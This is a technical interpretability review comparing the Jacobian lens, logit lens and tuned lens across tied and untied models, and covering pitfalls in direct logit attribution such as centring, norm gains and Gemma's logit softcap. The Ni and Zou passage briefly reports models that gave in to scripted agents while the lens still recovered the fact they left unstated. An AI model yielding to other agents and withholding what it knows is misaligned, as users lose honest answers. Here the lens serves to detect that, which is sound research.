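The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, uses derivatives in place of a trained prediction. For one text, a Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in the final vector for a tiny change in the vector at layer l. The lens uses an average of these:

J_l = average over texts and over positions t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)

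J-lens at layer l = softmax(norm(h_l J_l) W_U)

J_l is arranged here to multiply a row vector, as A_l does. If J_l is the identity, this is the logit lens.

Averaging over texts separates a vector's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one text. In a question about how many legs a spider has, strengthening the "spider" direction may make "eight" more likely. In most other texts about spiders it wouldn't, so the average should preserve the direction's effect on the word "spider" and weaken its effect on "eight". Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. For Sonnet 4.5, they took the derivative of the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts.

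The average also covers later positions, because a model may store a concept at one position and output it several words later. At the last layer, each vector affects only its own position, so for a text of S tokens the average over all pairs is the identity times 2/(S + 1). The normalisation cancels this factor, so the J-lens gives the same readout as the logit lens at that layer. *JLence* confirmed the factor exactly in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2.

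Fitting the Jacobian lens takes one backward pass per batch of text for each of the d dimensions, so the compute required doesn't grow with vocabulary size. Using small samples on a Mac, *JLence* computed a full set of matrices in about 90 seconds for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20 minutes for Gemma 2 9B.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the score of a single token w for models with RMSNorm. In the notation used here, it is

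z_w = h_l · (J_l Γ u_w) / r

where Γ is a diagonal matrix containing the final normalisation's gain γ, and r is the root mean square of h_l J_l. Every token has the same r, so it doesn't affect the ranking. An offset shared by all output vectors has no effect either. An offset in h_l is different, because its product with J_l Γ u_w varies from token to token.

The J-lens has no counterpart to the tuned lens's constant, so it doesn't remove an offset in h_l. A full linear approximation around the average vectors would be

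h_L ≈ h̄_L + (h_l − h̄_l) J_l

with bars for averages over text. The J-lens keeps only h_l J_l. GPT-Neo's shared offset could therefore still distort its readout, though nobody seems to have published a J-lens test on GPT-Neo, BLOOM or OPT.

Leaving out h̄_L also omits the later layers' average push towards common tokens. This is probably one reason the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token. Its KL divergence was higher than the logit lens's through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because they designed the lens to show what a layer contains, not what the model will output next.

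They compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt that require an unstated intermediate word, such as "Mars" in the question above. They scored each lens by how high it ranked that word at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two, including multi-step facts, and a large lead on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost none of the intermediate words where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

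Removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word also changed Sonnet's output on multi-step questions about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction for the same word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats usefulness for interventions as a main advantage of the J-lens over the other two.

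Like the other lenses, the J-lens can only output single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears in its readout as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and a word that spans several tokens may not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues also built vectors for about 12,700 common words, including words of several tokens. For each word, they averaged the model's internal vectors from just before the word appeared, then adjusted for how the vectors vary in general. They acknowledge that this method shares some of the tuned lens's problems.

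In roughly the first third of Sonnet's layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words or the average derivative fails to read it. Two modifications try to improve the average:

- *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters and computes a separate average for each, then combines them with learned weights.
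- The R-lens, from the Alignment Forum post *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers*, changes how the derivatives pass backwards through the network so that errors build up less.

*U-Space* (2026), which uses such lenses to study uncertainty in language models, tried the R-lens on its own task and found no improvement in early layers.

### Why the two matrices can differ

Both lenses estimate a linear map from a middle layer to the last, yet one shows "Mars" where the other shows "red". *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the average Jacobian to the best linear readout through a result related to Stein's lemma. The lemma implies that if a function's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, its average slope equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line.

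The function f(x) = x³ has the derivative 3x². If x follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the average derivative is 3, and the best-fit line also has a slope of 3. If x is instead −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3, but f(x) equals x at both points, so the best-fit line has a slope of 1. The average derivative describes what happens if we nudge x, while the line describes which outputs occur together with which inputs.

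The lemma assumes that x is Gaussian, but residual-stream vectors aren't, and rogue dimensions make them even less so. It also assumes that the output depends on x alone, while a transformer's final vector depends on earlier positions too. Information from those positions can be correlated with the current vector without passing through it, as in the example of the attention head that fetches "red". The tuned lens can use this correlation, which the derivative doesn't capture.

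The tuned lens minimises KL divergence at the current position, while the J-lens averages effects on all later positions. Their readouts can therefore differ even if both account for the model's coordinates correctly.

### The J-lens on GPT-2

The LessWrong replication that checked for token frequency mainly compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium, which both have tied embeddings. On 60 new prompts, it measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and, by the post's count, at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The post counts the remaining layer as a win for the J-lens, but it reports ranks of 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, which would put the logit lens slightly ahead. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens's median rank was between 1 and 43 at every layer tested, while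 the J-lens's was in the thousands in early layers and about 5 to 38 in the last two.

Sample size doesn't seem to explain the result. The first fit used only 30 texts, compared with 1,000 in the original paper, but a fit on 150 gave nearly the same ranks. In Sonnet 4.5, ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat both other lenses at finding intermediate words. People who publish J-lenses for open models often use about 100 texts, as solarkyle did in *jspace lenses* for several Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6 27B.

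The choice of positions to average over mattered more. When the replication left out the first 32 positions of each text, the J-lens's typical median rank in early layers improved from 8,320 to 408. Gurnee and colleagues found that this choice made no meaningful difference in Sonnet. The first few positions may have distorted GPT-2's average Jacobian, but the J-lens still did worse at every layer without them.

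The frequency check removed the fixed score that favours common words, which worsened both lenses at layer 0 of GPT-2 small. The median rank rose from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens and from 43 to 910 for the logit lens. A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a median of about 25,000, so without the score the J-lens ranked the right tokens worse than chance at this layer. This is perhaps because the J-lens favours rare tokens and the score had offset that.

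The replication also showed that ranks can be misleading. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l made the J-lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across all 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas and spaces. The entries that were kept mostly belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

Next-token rank isn't a fair test of the J-lens's main purpose. The original paper reports that the J-lens is worse than the logit lens at next-token prediction, so the GPT-2 result partly confirms that finding. The replication also tested predictions of the next five tokens, which comes closer to what the J-lens is for. The J-lens again did worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 small.

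Even that test uses words that appear in the text, so the replication didn't test the J-lens's claimed ability to find words that the model uses internally but never writes. GPT-2 may also be too weak at multi-step questions for a test of that ability to work. The result is good evidence against using the J-lens as a general replacement for the logit lens on GPT-2, but it doesn't show whether tying is the reason.

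### Gemma, Llama and Qwen

The J-lens can also help in other tied models. The online tutorial *The Jacobian lens* ran six sets of prompts from the original comparison on a small model, which has a tied output matrix according to the companion page, *The logit lens*. The J-lens beat the logit lens on all six sets. On the set about typing errors, it scored 0.78 out of 1 and the logit lens scored 0.43.

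*JLence* compared tied and untied models on the prompt that requires finding the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. It also measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own prediction on ordinary text.

| Model | Embeddings | J-lens rank of "Paris" | Middle-layer agreement with the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | tied | 2 to 4 at layers 7 to 13 | logit lens equal or better |
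| Gemma 2 2B | tied | about 89 at layers 7 and 8 | not reported |
| Gemma 2 9B | tied | top by layer 25 | J-lens 11 to 14%, logit lens 6 to 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | untied | 11 to 61 at layers 8 to 10 | J-lens 11%, logit lens 3% (layer 19) |

In all four models, "Paris" entered the J-lens's top 100 between 12 and 26 layers earlier than it entered the logit lens's top 100. The improvement is at least as clear in the tied models as in the untied one. This is only one prompt, though it is the kind the J-lens was designed for.

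The last column varies more with model size than with tying. The J-lens has no advantage in Qwen2.5 1.5B but does in both Qwen2.5 7B and the tied Gemma 2 9B. GPT-2 small and medium, which are smaller still, fit this pattern. Sonnet 4.5 doesn't seem to fit, since the J-lens predicts its output worse than the logit lens does. However, that comparison rests largely on KL divergence, and Anthropic hasn't said whether Sonnet's embeddings are tied.

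Ni and Zou ran a larger comparison, with hundreds of questions per model and preregistered hypotheses. The scores below come from models that had given in to the scripted agents. They show how many percentage points more often a lens ranked the unstated fact in its top 100 tokens than an unrelated control. For the last column, Ni and Zou hid the model's earlier answer from it.

| Model | Embeddings | J-lens | Logit lens | J-lens advantage with earlier answer hidden |
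|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | probably tied | 85 | 6 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | tied | 24 | 5 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | probably untied | 22 | 0 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | untied | 3 | 0 | 21 |

Ni and Zou don't say which models are tied. The entries for the two Qwen models are based on the assumption that they follow Qwen3, which ties its embeddings at 4B and below but not at 8B and above. The J-lens's advantage in the main test ranges from 19 to 79 points in the tied models and from 3 to 22 in the untied ones, but Qwen3.5 4B alone accounts for the large spread. When the earlier answer is hidden, the advantage is almost the same in the tied Gemma and the untied Llama.

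The choice of layers affects these differences. For Qwen3.6 27B and Llama, Ni and Zou chose layers where the J-lens had already done better than the logit lens on separate development questions. A different rule selected only layer 62 of 64 in Qwen3.6 27B, and the lenses didn't differ significantly there. The layers for Gemma and Qwen3.5 4B were chosen without looking at the logit lens, so their results are better evidence that the J-lens has an advantage.

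When Gemma answered alone, the J-lens scored 82 points, only 4 more than the logit lens, so most of its advantage appeared after Gemma had given in. In both Qwen models, the J-lens detected the fact many layers earlier than the logit lens and did better in every condition.

A lens fitted on one version of a model may also work less well on another. Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform that hosts ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models, fitted its Gemma lens on the base model. On the instruction-tuned version, that lens scored 11 points, while a lens fitted on the instruction-tuned version scored 24. For Llama, refitting the lens on 100 Wikipedia texts changed the results at individual layers by only 1 to 5 points.

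Much of the J-lens's advantage also depends on counting only the top 100 tokens. When Ni and Zou compared the ranks of the fact and the control directly, the advantage remained in Qwen3.5 4B and Llama but disappeared in Qwen3.6 27B, and in Gemma the logit lens did slightly better. The logit lens had ranked the right fact above the control in Gemma, but mostly below the top 100. Of the two models where the advantage remained, one probably has tied embeddings and the other has untied embeddings.

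## Are the early layers of tied models harder to decode?

In all three pairs of tied and untied models that Lopardo and colleagues compared, the tuned lens was further from the final output in the early layers of the tied model. The opposite might seem likely, because a tied model uses the same token vectors at its input and output, which could leave the lens less to correct. Lopardo and colleagues attribute the result to training, which they say fits the shared matrix mainly to its output role and leaves the early layers with poor input vectors.

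The evidence that the shared matrix resembles an output matrix is good, but the lens results are weaker. In two of the three pairs, the tied model's lens predicted tokens worse than a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which suggests the lens was badly fitted.

### Which matrix the shared one resembles

The main comparison uses the two OLMo 1B models. Separately trained models have unrelated coordinate systems, so comparing their token vectors directly gives cosine similarities close to zero. Lopardo and colleagues therefore fitted a map from one matrix to the other, either a rotation or an arbitrary linear map, and averaged the cosine similarity over all tokens.

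| Matrices compared | After rotation | After linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Tied matrix and untied output matrix | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| Tied matrix and untied input matrix | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| Untied input and untied output matrix | 0.440 | 0.574 |

Fitting a map makes even unrelated matrices look somewhat alike, so the right baseline for these numbers is the value for random matrices, not zero. For random matrices with |V| rows and d columns, the best linear map gives an average cosine of about √(d/|V|), which is 0.20 for OLMo 1B. For rotations, Saldaña Ulloa measured 0.171 with random matrices of the same shape. All the values in the table are well above these baselines, so the shared matrix has something in common with both untied matrices, and clearly more with the output matrix.

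Lopardo and colleagues got the same answer without a fitted map by taking each token's ten nearest tokens in one matrix and counting how many were also among its ten nearest in the other. The tied OLMo matrix shares 73% of these neighbours with the untied output matrix and 50% with the untied input matrix. For Qwen3 4B (tied) and 8B (untied), the figures are 71% and 37%. For GPT-Neo 2.7B and Pythia 2.8B, the difference is only four points, at 41% and 37%. Pythia's own two matrices share 61%, so for this pair, the model a matrix comes from matters more than its role.

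An untied model's input and output vectors can be compared directly because both belong to the same residual stream. *Representational Capacity* (2026) finds that a token's two vectors are largely perpendicular in untied models, with an average cosine of 0.012 in the untied OLMo 1B. An untied embedding therefore barely raises its own token's logit under the logit lens, which fits the absence of an input echo in these models.

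The embedding and unembedding matrices can arrange tokens in similar patterns even when their vectors are perpendicular. Saldaña Ulloa combined several similarity measures into an index that is 0 for random matrices and 1 for tied ones. Six Pythia models, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, scored between 0.23 and 0.35. The length of training also affects how similar an untied model's matrices are. In Pythia 160M, one of the measures, which compares the overall arrangement of the tokens, rose from 0.015 to 0.494 by step 4,000 and then fell to 0.210 by the end of training.

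### Why the output role dominates

Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo 1B from scratch and recorded the gradients that reached the shared matrix from its input and output roles. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output role supplied about 70% of the total gradient size.

Untied models show a similar imbalance. By step 20,000 of the untied OLMo 1B's training, the output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with their starting values, while the input vectors averaged 0.87. In Pythia 1B, the gap had narrowed by the end of training, with averages of 0.21 for the output vectors and 0.32 for the input vectors.

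Lopardo and colleagues suggest that the output matrix changes faster than the input matrix because it connects directly to the loss. Output vectors also get more updates, since each one gets a gradient at every position, while an input vector gets one only when its token appears in the text. If this were the main reason for the imbalance, the imbalance should be far larger for rare tokens, but the factor of about 3.2 that Saldaña Ulloa found in Pythia 160M hardly varies with token frequency.

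They also tested the role of the gradients by training one tied OLMo 1B normally and another with its input gradients multiplied by 5, then comparing both with the untied model after 10,000 steps.

| Tied model | Similarity to untied input matrix | Similarity to untied output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

Both numbers moved in the predicted direction, but only slightly. With an initial split of 30 to 70, multiplying the input side by 5 should raise its share to about 68%, but the matrix still looked much more like an output matrix. Gradient size therefore seems to explain only a small part of the resemblance, at least over 10,000 steps. One possible reason is that output gradients point in more consistent directions from step to step, so they add up while input gradients partly cancel.

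The comparison is also biased against the input matrix. A cosine of 0.87 with the starting values means that about three quarters of an input vector's squared length is still random noise from initialisation, which a separately trained model would not be expected to reproduce. In a shorter version of the experiment, the normally trained model's similarity to the untied input matrix at step 1,000 was 0.172, almost exactly the chance level for a rotation. Training had given the untied input matrix hardly any structure yet that another matrix could resemble. This is less of a problem for the fully trained matrices, provided that OLMo's input vectors eventually move as far from their starting values as Pythia 1B's did.

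Rebalancing the gradients didn't improve the model. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose from 35.71 to 36.64, and the benchmark results were mixed. Lopardo and colleagues don't report tuned lens results for the rescaled model. The intervention links the gradients to the shape of the matrix, but the link between that shape and the readout of early layers rests on comparing different models.

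### The tuned lens did worse than guessing

For that comparison, Lopardo and colleagues trained translators for the same number of steps on every model and measured the remaining KL divergence. The table shows their input-layer results in bits, next to the uniform-guess ceiling, log2|V|.

| Tied and untied model | Tied | Untied | Ceiling | Even guess, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, two versions | 9.2 | 7.0 | 15.6 | 12 |
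| GPT-Neo 2.7B and Pythia 2.8B | about 17 | about 7 | 15.6 | 12 |
| Qwen3 4B and 8B | about 25 | about 12 | 17.2 | 13 |

The average divergence of an even guess from the model's output is the ceiling minus the model's average entropy. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that at the end of pretraining this entropy equals the model's average loss, in both the Pythia and OLMo 2 families. Saldaña Ulloa measured a loss of 3.9 bits per token for Pythia 1B on Wikipedia text, so the last column is each ceiling minus 4 bits. The true entropy will differ somewhat between models and texts.

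GPT-Neo's 17 bits and Qwen3 4B's 25 bits are both above the ceiling, and exceed the estimate for a uniform guess by about 5 and 12 bits, respectively. After the input layer, GPT-Neo's gap to Pythia grows from 10 to 15 bits before it narrows.

A lack of useful information in the layer can't explain this. Setting a translator's matrix A_l to zero makes its output independent of the layer, so a fully trained translator should never do worse than the best constant guess.

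The final normalisation rescales every vector to a standard size, so the translator can't make all the logits equal by shrinking its output to zero, and it usually can't produce an exactly even guess. But it can still produce a constant guess that favours common tokens, which is much better than an even one. The normalisation is therefore unlikely to account for an excess of 5 or 12 bits.

Other results also suggest that the lenses were poorly fitted:

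- The tuned lens that Belrose and colleagues trained for GPT-Neo 2.7B worked, although it kept the model's last layer.
- In both Qwen3 models, the KL divergence rises again in the final layers, where a lens should have the least left to correct.
- *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied the tuned lens to the tied GPT-2 XL and three untied models. In all four, the top guesses in early layers were mostly very common tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but only 33% of the final predictions. A translator for a tied model can evidently learn to fall back on token frequency.

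Tying could make a lens slower to fit without making the layer less informative. If training starts from the logit lens, as in the original recipe, a tied model's translator for the raw embeddings usually begins by confidently predicting the input token, or in GPT-Neo probably one fixed token. Confident errors can raise the loss far more than a uniform guess would. If an untied model's lens starts from something closer to noise, it has less to correct, and the same number of steps will bring it closer to its best fit. Lopardo and colleagues don't describe how they initialised their translators, so this explanation is a guess.

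### What the OLMo comparison supports

The OLMo lenses, at 9.2 and 7.0 bits, are both below the 15.6-bit ceiling and the estimated 12 bits for a uniform guess, so each learned something useful about its model's output. The two models have the same vocabulary, width and normalisation, so none of these can explain the 2.2-bit gap.

Guessing from token frequency alone gives a stricter baseline. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) puts the entropy of English token frequencies at roughly 10.5 bits for tokenizers trained on 100 million characters. Subtracting 4 bits for the model's own entropy, as before, leaves about 6.5 bits. The untied OLMo is close to this baseline at 7.0 bits, while the tied model is well above it at 9.2.

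By this estimate, the untied model's lens did about as well as a prediction that ignores the text, and the tied model's lens did worse. The estimate is rough because OLMo's tokenizer and text differ from those in the entropy measurement. But if it is close, the tied model's translator hadn't finished training either, and longer training would close at least part of the gap.

Missing information is also unlikely to be the cause because both versions of OLMo appear to give the lens the same information at the input layer. That layer appears to be the raw embedding, before any layer has added to it, because Lopardo and colleagues treat layer 1 as the next step. OLMo adds no position vector, so the raw embedding identifies only the current token, whether or not the model is tied. The two versions can therefore differ only in how easily an affine map turns that information into a prediction.

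A real difference of that kind is plausible. An untied model can arrange its input vectors so that a linear map gives a good guess at the next token, while a tied model has to arrange the same vectors to suit the output. The first MLP can then convert them, as in GPT-2, in a way that an affine map can't. In that case, a higher KL divergence at the input layer would mean that the model does the conversion one step later. Lopardo and colleagues instead infer that the first layer contributes less, though they acknowledge that later layers may compensate for the difference.

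Matched training runs suggest that if tying worsens the input vectors, this does little harm to small models' predictions. Batley and Saha (2026), in *Leviathan*, trained a tied model with 407 million parameters and an untied one with the same layers, data order and random seed. Untying raised the total to about 611 million parameters, yet the untied model finished with a slightly higher loss, 2.801 nats against 2.784. *onóna* also reports a higher loss with a separate output matrix, by 0.009 nats in a model with 142 million parameters and by 0.003 in one with 330 million. These differences are small, and neither comparison tests early-layer readouts directly, but the results make it harder to argue that poor input vectors handicap tied models of this size.

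The OLMo gap could also have causes other than tying, because the two models were trained on different versions of the data and there is only one run of each. The other pairs differ in more ways. GPT-Neo and Pythia have different tokenizers, and GPT-Neo's token vectors share a large offset. Qwen3 8B is wider than Qwen3 4B and has twice as many parameters, and Alibaba hasn't published the training data for either. All three comparisons point the same way, which is some evidence that tying makes early layers harder for a tuned lens to fit, but they don't give a usable estimate of how much harder.

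### What a matched experiment would need

Saldaña Ulloa also lists a clean comparison of tied and untied models within one family as future work. Batley and Saha's design is a good template because it changes the embeddings while keeping the layers, data order, seed and optimiser settings fixed. The comparison would need several seeds per setting, since Batley and Saha used only one.

Optimiser settings also change the output matrix. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small OLMo-style models and measured the effective rank of each output matrix, meaning how evenly it uses the available dimensions. Batch size and weight decay strongly affected it. Models with 28 million non-embedding parameters and nearly the same loss had effective ranks from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. A difference between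 the output matrices of two separately developed models could therefore come from these settings.

A tied and an untied model can't have both the same layers and the same total number of parameters, because untying adds a matrix. For a question about readouts, matching the layers makes more sense, since the lens reads their outputs. Comparing several checkpoints would also help, because a single early comparison could be misleading. Batley and Saha's untied model was 0.178 nats behind the tied one after 0.26 billion training tokens but only 0.017 behind after 8.4 billion.

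Each of the lens's translators should be trained until its KL divergence stops falling, ideally from more than one starting point. The results should also include the best constant guess for each model, and a layer's readout would count as informative only to the extent that it beats that guess.

Part of this can be tested without training new language models, because both OLMo 1B models are public. A researcher could train each model's translators for longer and fit a constant-only lens to each model. If the 2.2-bit gap closes, slow fitting was the cause. If a gap remains and each model's trained lens beats its constant-only lens, the tied model's early layers are harder to decode with an affine map, though the different training data could still be the cause.

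## How do tying and vocabulary change direct logit attribution scores?

Direct logit attribution divides a model's final logit among the components that wrote to the residual stream. It needs no training, so it avoids the fitting problems of the tuned lens. But every score for a single token includes an arbitrary offset, and the usual way of removing it depends on the vocabulary. In tied models, the current token also gets a large score from its own embedding, which later components have to counteract.

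Subtracting one token's score from another's removes the arbitrary constant that can be added to every logit without changing the softmax output, and most of the dependence on vocabulary. This works less well in Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, which soft-cap their logits before the softmax.

### The arbitrary part of a score

Let o_c be the output of component c, u_t the column of W_U for token t with the gain of the final normalisation multiplied in, and s the frozen divisor. In this shorter notation, the score is

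score(c, t) = o_c · u_t / s

(For LayerNorm, o_c already has its mean entry subtracted.)

Adding the same vector m to every column of the unembedding matrix changes component c's score for every token by o_c · m / s. Summed over all components, these changes shift every logit by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same even though the components' scores have changed.

In an untied model, the training loss is the same for every choice of m, so the average column depends on the starting weights and the optimiser. The work on Coupled Adam showed that the optimiser can make this average drift. In a tied model, m affects the loss because it is also part of every input embedding. But after training, a researcher can copy the matrix and shift only the output copy, so the raw scores are just as arbitrary.

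The following example uses three tokens, a width of 2 and a divisor of 1. The columns are (2, 2) for "Paris", (2, 0) for "London" and (−1, 1) for "the". An attention head outputs (3, 0) and an MLP outputs (0, 2).

| Score | Head | MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, "Paris" | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Raw, "London" | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Raw, "the" | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Raw, "Paris", after adding m = (−2, 1) to every column | 0 | 6 | 6 |
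| Centred, "Paris" | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Centred, "Paris", after adding "Berlin" to the vocabulary | 2.25 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| "Paris" minus "London" | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the raw scores, the head seems to matter more for "Paris" than the MLP does. Adding m reverses the order without changing any probability.

Centring subtracts the average column from every column, so the scores are the same with or without m. However, the average depends on which tokens are in the vocabulary. Adding "Berlin", with the same column as "London", is enough to make the MLP score higher than the head.

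Every row of the matrix counts equally in this average, even padding and tokens that never occur in text. A little padding hardly changes the average. For example, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Gemma 3 4B can have 262,144 or 262,208 rows, and the 64 extra rows are 0.02% of the total. The choice of real tokens matters more. GPT-2's average is mostly over English words and fragments, while Gemma's includes many tokens from other languages, so a centred score for "Paris" is relative to a different set of alternatives in each model.

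The logit difference in the last row of the table depends on which token the correct capital is compared with, but not on m or the other tokens. When the comparison token is "London", the head contributes 0 and the MLP contributes 4. When it is "the", the head contributes 9 and the MLP contributes 2. The head raises the logits of both capitals relative to "the", and the MLP raises the logit of the correct capital relative to "London".

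*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used a logit difference to study how GPT-2 small predicts the third letter of an acronym. The model often fails when that letter is A or S. The paper used the attribution scores to identify head 10 in layer 10 as the main source of the errors, then projected that head's output onto the unembedding columns for different capital letters. Subtracting the average over the 26 capitals would make the baseline independent of the rest of the vocabulary, and would work in any model that has each capital as a single token.

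Another option is to weight the average by the model's own probabilities:

o_c · (u_t − Σ_j p_j u_j) / s

This is the rate at which the log-probability of t changes as the component's output is scaled up, with s held fixed. The vector m cancels because the probabilities sum to 1, and tokens the model never predicts have almost no weight. But all scores shrink when the model is confident. In the example, "Paris" has a probability of 98%, so the MLP scores only 0.07 and the head less than 0.001.

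### Two kinds of centring

Centring over the vocabulary subtracts the same vector from every column of W_U. Centring over the width subtracts the mean of each component's d output entries from each of those entries. Interpretability code often does both, but the two operations rely on different properties of the model.

Vocabulary centring is safe when the logits go straight into a softmax, because softmax ignores a constant added to all of them. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, centring makes researchers "less misled by components that just add something to every logit".

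Width centring is safe when every component reads the residual stream through LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean anyway. Without its gain and bias, LayerNorm turns both (3, 1) and (2, 0) into (1, −1). RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so it turns (3, 1) into about (1.34, 0.45). Centring the vector first would give (1, −1), whose second entry has the opposite sign. The TransformerLens documentation therefore says to switch off this centring when folding the gain of an RMSNorm model into its weights.

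In a tied model, the code also has to separate the embedding and unembedding matrices before centring the unembedding columns. Otherwise, centring would change the input embeddings too, and therefore the model's predictions. TransformerLens avoids this by making a separate copy of the unembedding.

Earlier versions of TransformerLens folded in the gain and centred the weights by default on loading, but version 3 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the processing. After an upgrade, the same analysis can produce different scores. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends turning the processing back on for direct logit attribution, because the original weights give "different (wrong) attributions".

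The error in the scores depends on which step is missing. Leaving out vocabulary centring changes raw scores but not logit differences, whereas leaving out the gain can change both. In the Paris example, if the gain on the second entry were 0.5 and the columns didn't include it, the MLP's correct contribution to the logit difference would be 2, not 4.

Applying the gain twice is also a mistake. A tutorial for the Tuned Lens package loads GPT-2 with folding turned off, because a tuned lens applies the final normalisation itself.

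### Scaling and softcapping in Gemma

Gemma models multiply each token's embedding by √d before it enters the residual stream, but don't apply this factor to the output matrix. In Gemma 2 2B, where the width d is 2,304, the factor is 48. Calculating the embedding's contribution from the stored matrix alone therefore gives a number 48 times too small. According to the TransformerLens documentation, Gemma's embedding module already applies the factor, so code that multiplies by it again would make the contribution 48 times too large.

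The gain is another source of mistakes, because Gemma 2 and 3 store the gain minus 1. The Gemma 3 code in EasyDeL, an open-source model library, multiplies by 1 plus the stored weight, and NVIDIA's *bridge.models.gemma.gemma2 provider* uses the same convention for Gemma 2. Code that folds in the stored weight without adding 1 would turn a gain of 1.2 into 0.2.

The first Gemma normalised only the inputs to each attention layer and MLP. Gemma 2 also normalises their outputs before adding them to the residual stream. Splitting an attention layer's output among its heads in Gemma 2 therefore requires a second frozen divisor and the gain of the extra normalisation.

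The final softcap causes a more basic problem. According to *Gemma 2*, the model replaces each logit z with

30 tanh(z / 30)

which keeps all logits between −30 and 30. Direct logit attribution still splits the uncapped logits exactly, but these are no longer what the softmax receives.

With a softcap, adding the same amount to every logit changes the probabilities. Suppose two tokens have uncapped logits of 10 and 0. After capping, they are 9.6 and 0, so the odds are about 15,000 to 1. Adding 30 to both gives 40 and 30, which the cap reduces to 26.1 and 22.8. The uncapped difference is still 10, but the odds are now only about 26 to 1. A component that raises all logits equally can therefore greatly lower the top token's odds, even though it doesn't change any uncapped logit difference.

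This is why TransformerLens turns off vocabulary centring for any model with a final softcap. Researchers can still compare two uncapped logits, but they need to say that the logits are uncapped, because the result doesn't give the odds between the tokens.

The cap has a large effect in practice. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) studied experiments that replace part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another prompt. Halfway between the two states, the uncapped logits of the two possible answers in Gemma 2 had a median size of 42, or 1.4 times the cap. At that size, the cap passes on only about 22% of a small change in the logit. A first-order formula for the largest possible effect was off by a median of 28% in Gemma 2, compared with 2.1 to 5.6% in the models without a cap. Removing the cap eliminated most, but not all, of this difference.

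There is also no single correct way to split a capped logit among components. One method multiplies each contribution by the slope of the cap, which is 0.22 at a logit of 42. This approximates the effect of small changes to a component, but the results don't add up to the capped logit. Multiplying by the ratio of the capped to the uncapped logit, 0.63, makes them add up, but the results are a poor guide to the effect of changing a component. At this logit, the two methods' scores differ by a factor of almost three.

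Not all later Gemma models keep the cap. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says Gemma 3 replaces softcapping with QK-norm, which normalises the queries and keys that attention heads compare. QK-norm can only replace the caps inside the attention layers, but according to the documentation for Google's Gemma library, Gemma 3 4B has no final cap either. Gemma 4 has a final cap again, set to 30 in a configuration file on Hugging Face. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says the model normalises both the inputs and outputs of its layers with RMSNorm.

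| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final softcap | none | 30 | none | 30 |
| Normalises layer outputs | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Vocabulary centring preserves predictions | yes | no | yes | no |
| Width centring preserves predictions | no | no | no | no |

### The current token's score in tied models

The input echo also appears in direct logit attribution. Ignoring the gain, the current token's embedding in a tied model contributes |e_t|² / s to that token's own logit, or √d times that in Gemma. Untied models usually don't have this effect.

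Suppose a tied and an untied model both read "New" and end up with the same logits, 0 for "New" and 15 for "York". The scores could look like this:

| | "New" | "York" |
|---|---|---|
| Tied model, embedding | 12 | 2 |
| Tied model, all later components | −12 | 13 |
| Untied model, embedding | 0 | 0 |
| Untied model, all later components | 0 | 15 |

In the tied model, the later components have a total score of −12 for "New". They may only be removing what the embedding added, though a researcher might conclude that they suppress repetition or an earlier prediction of "New" as the next word. The untied model makes the same prediction as the tied model without any negative scores.

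The negative score is still a real effect, since deleting the component responsible would raise the logit of "New". But it isn't evidence that something in the text had made "New" a plausible next word. Some attention heads do lower the logits of words that earlier layers had predicted, but a researcher can't tell from a negative score alone whether that has happened.

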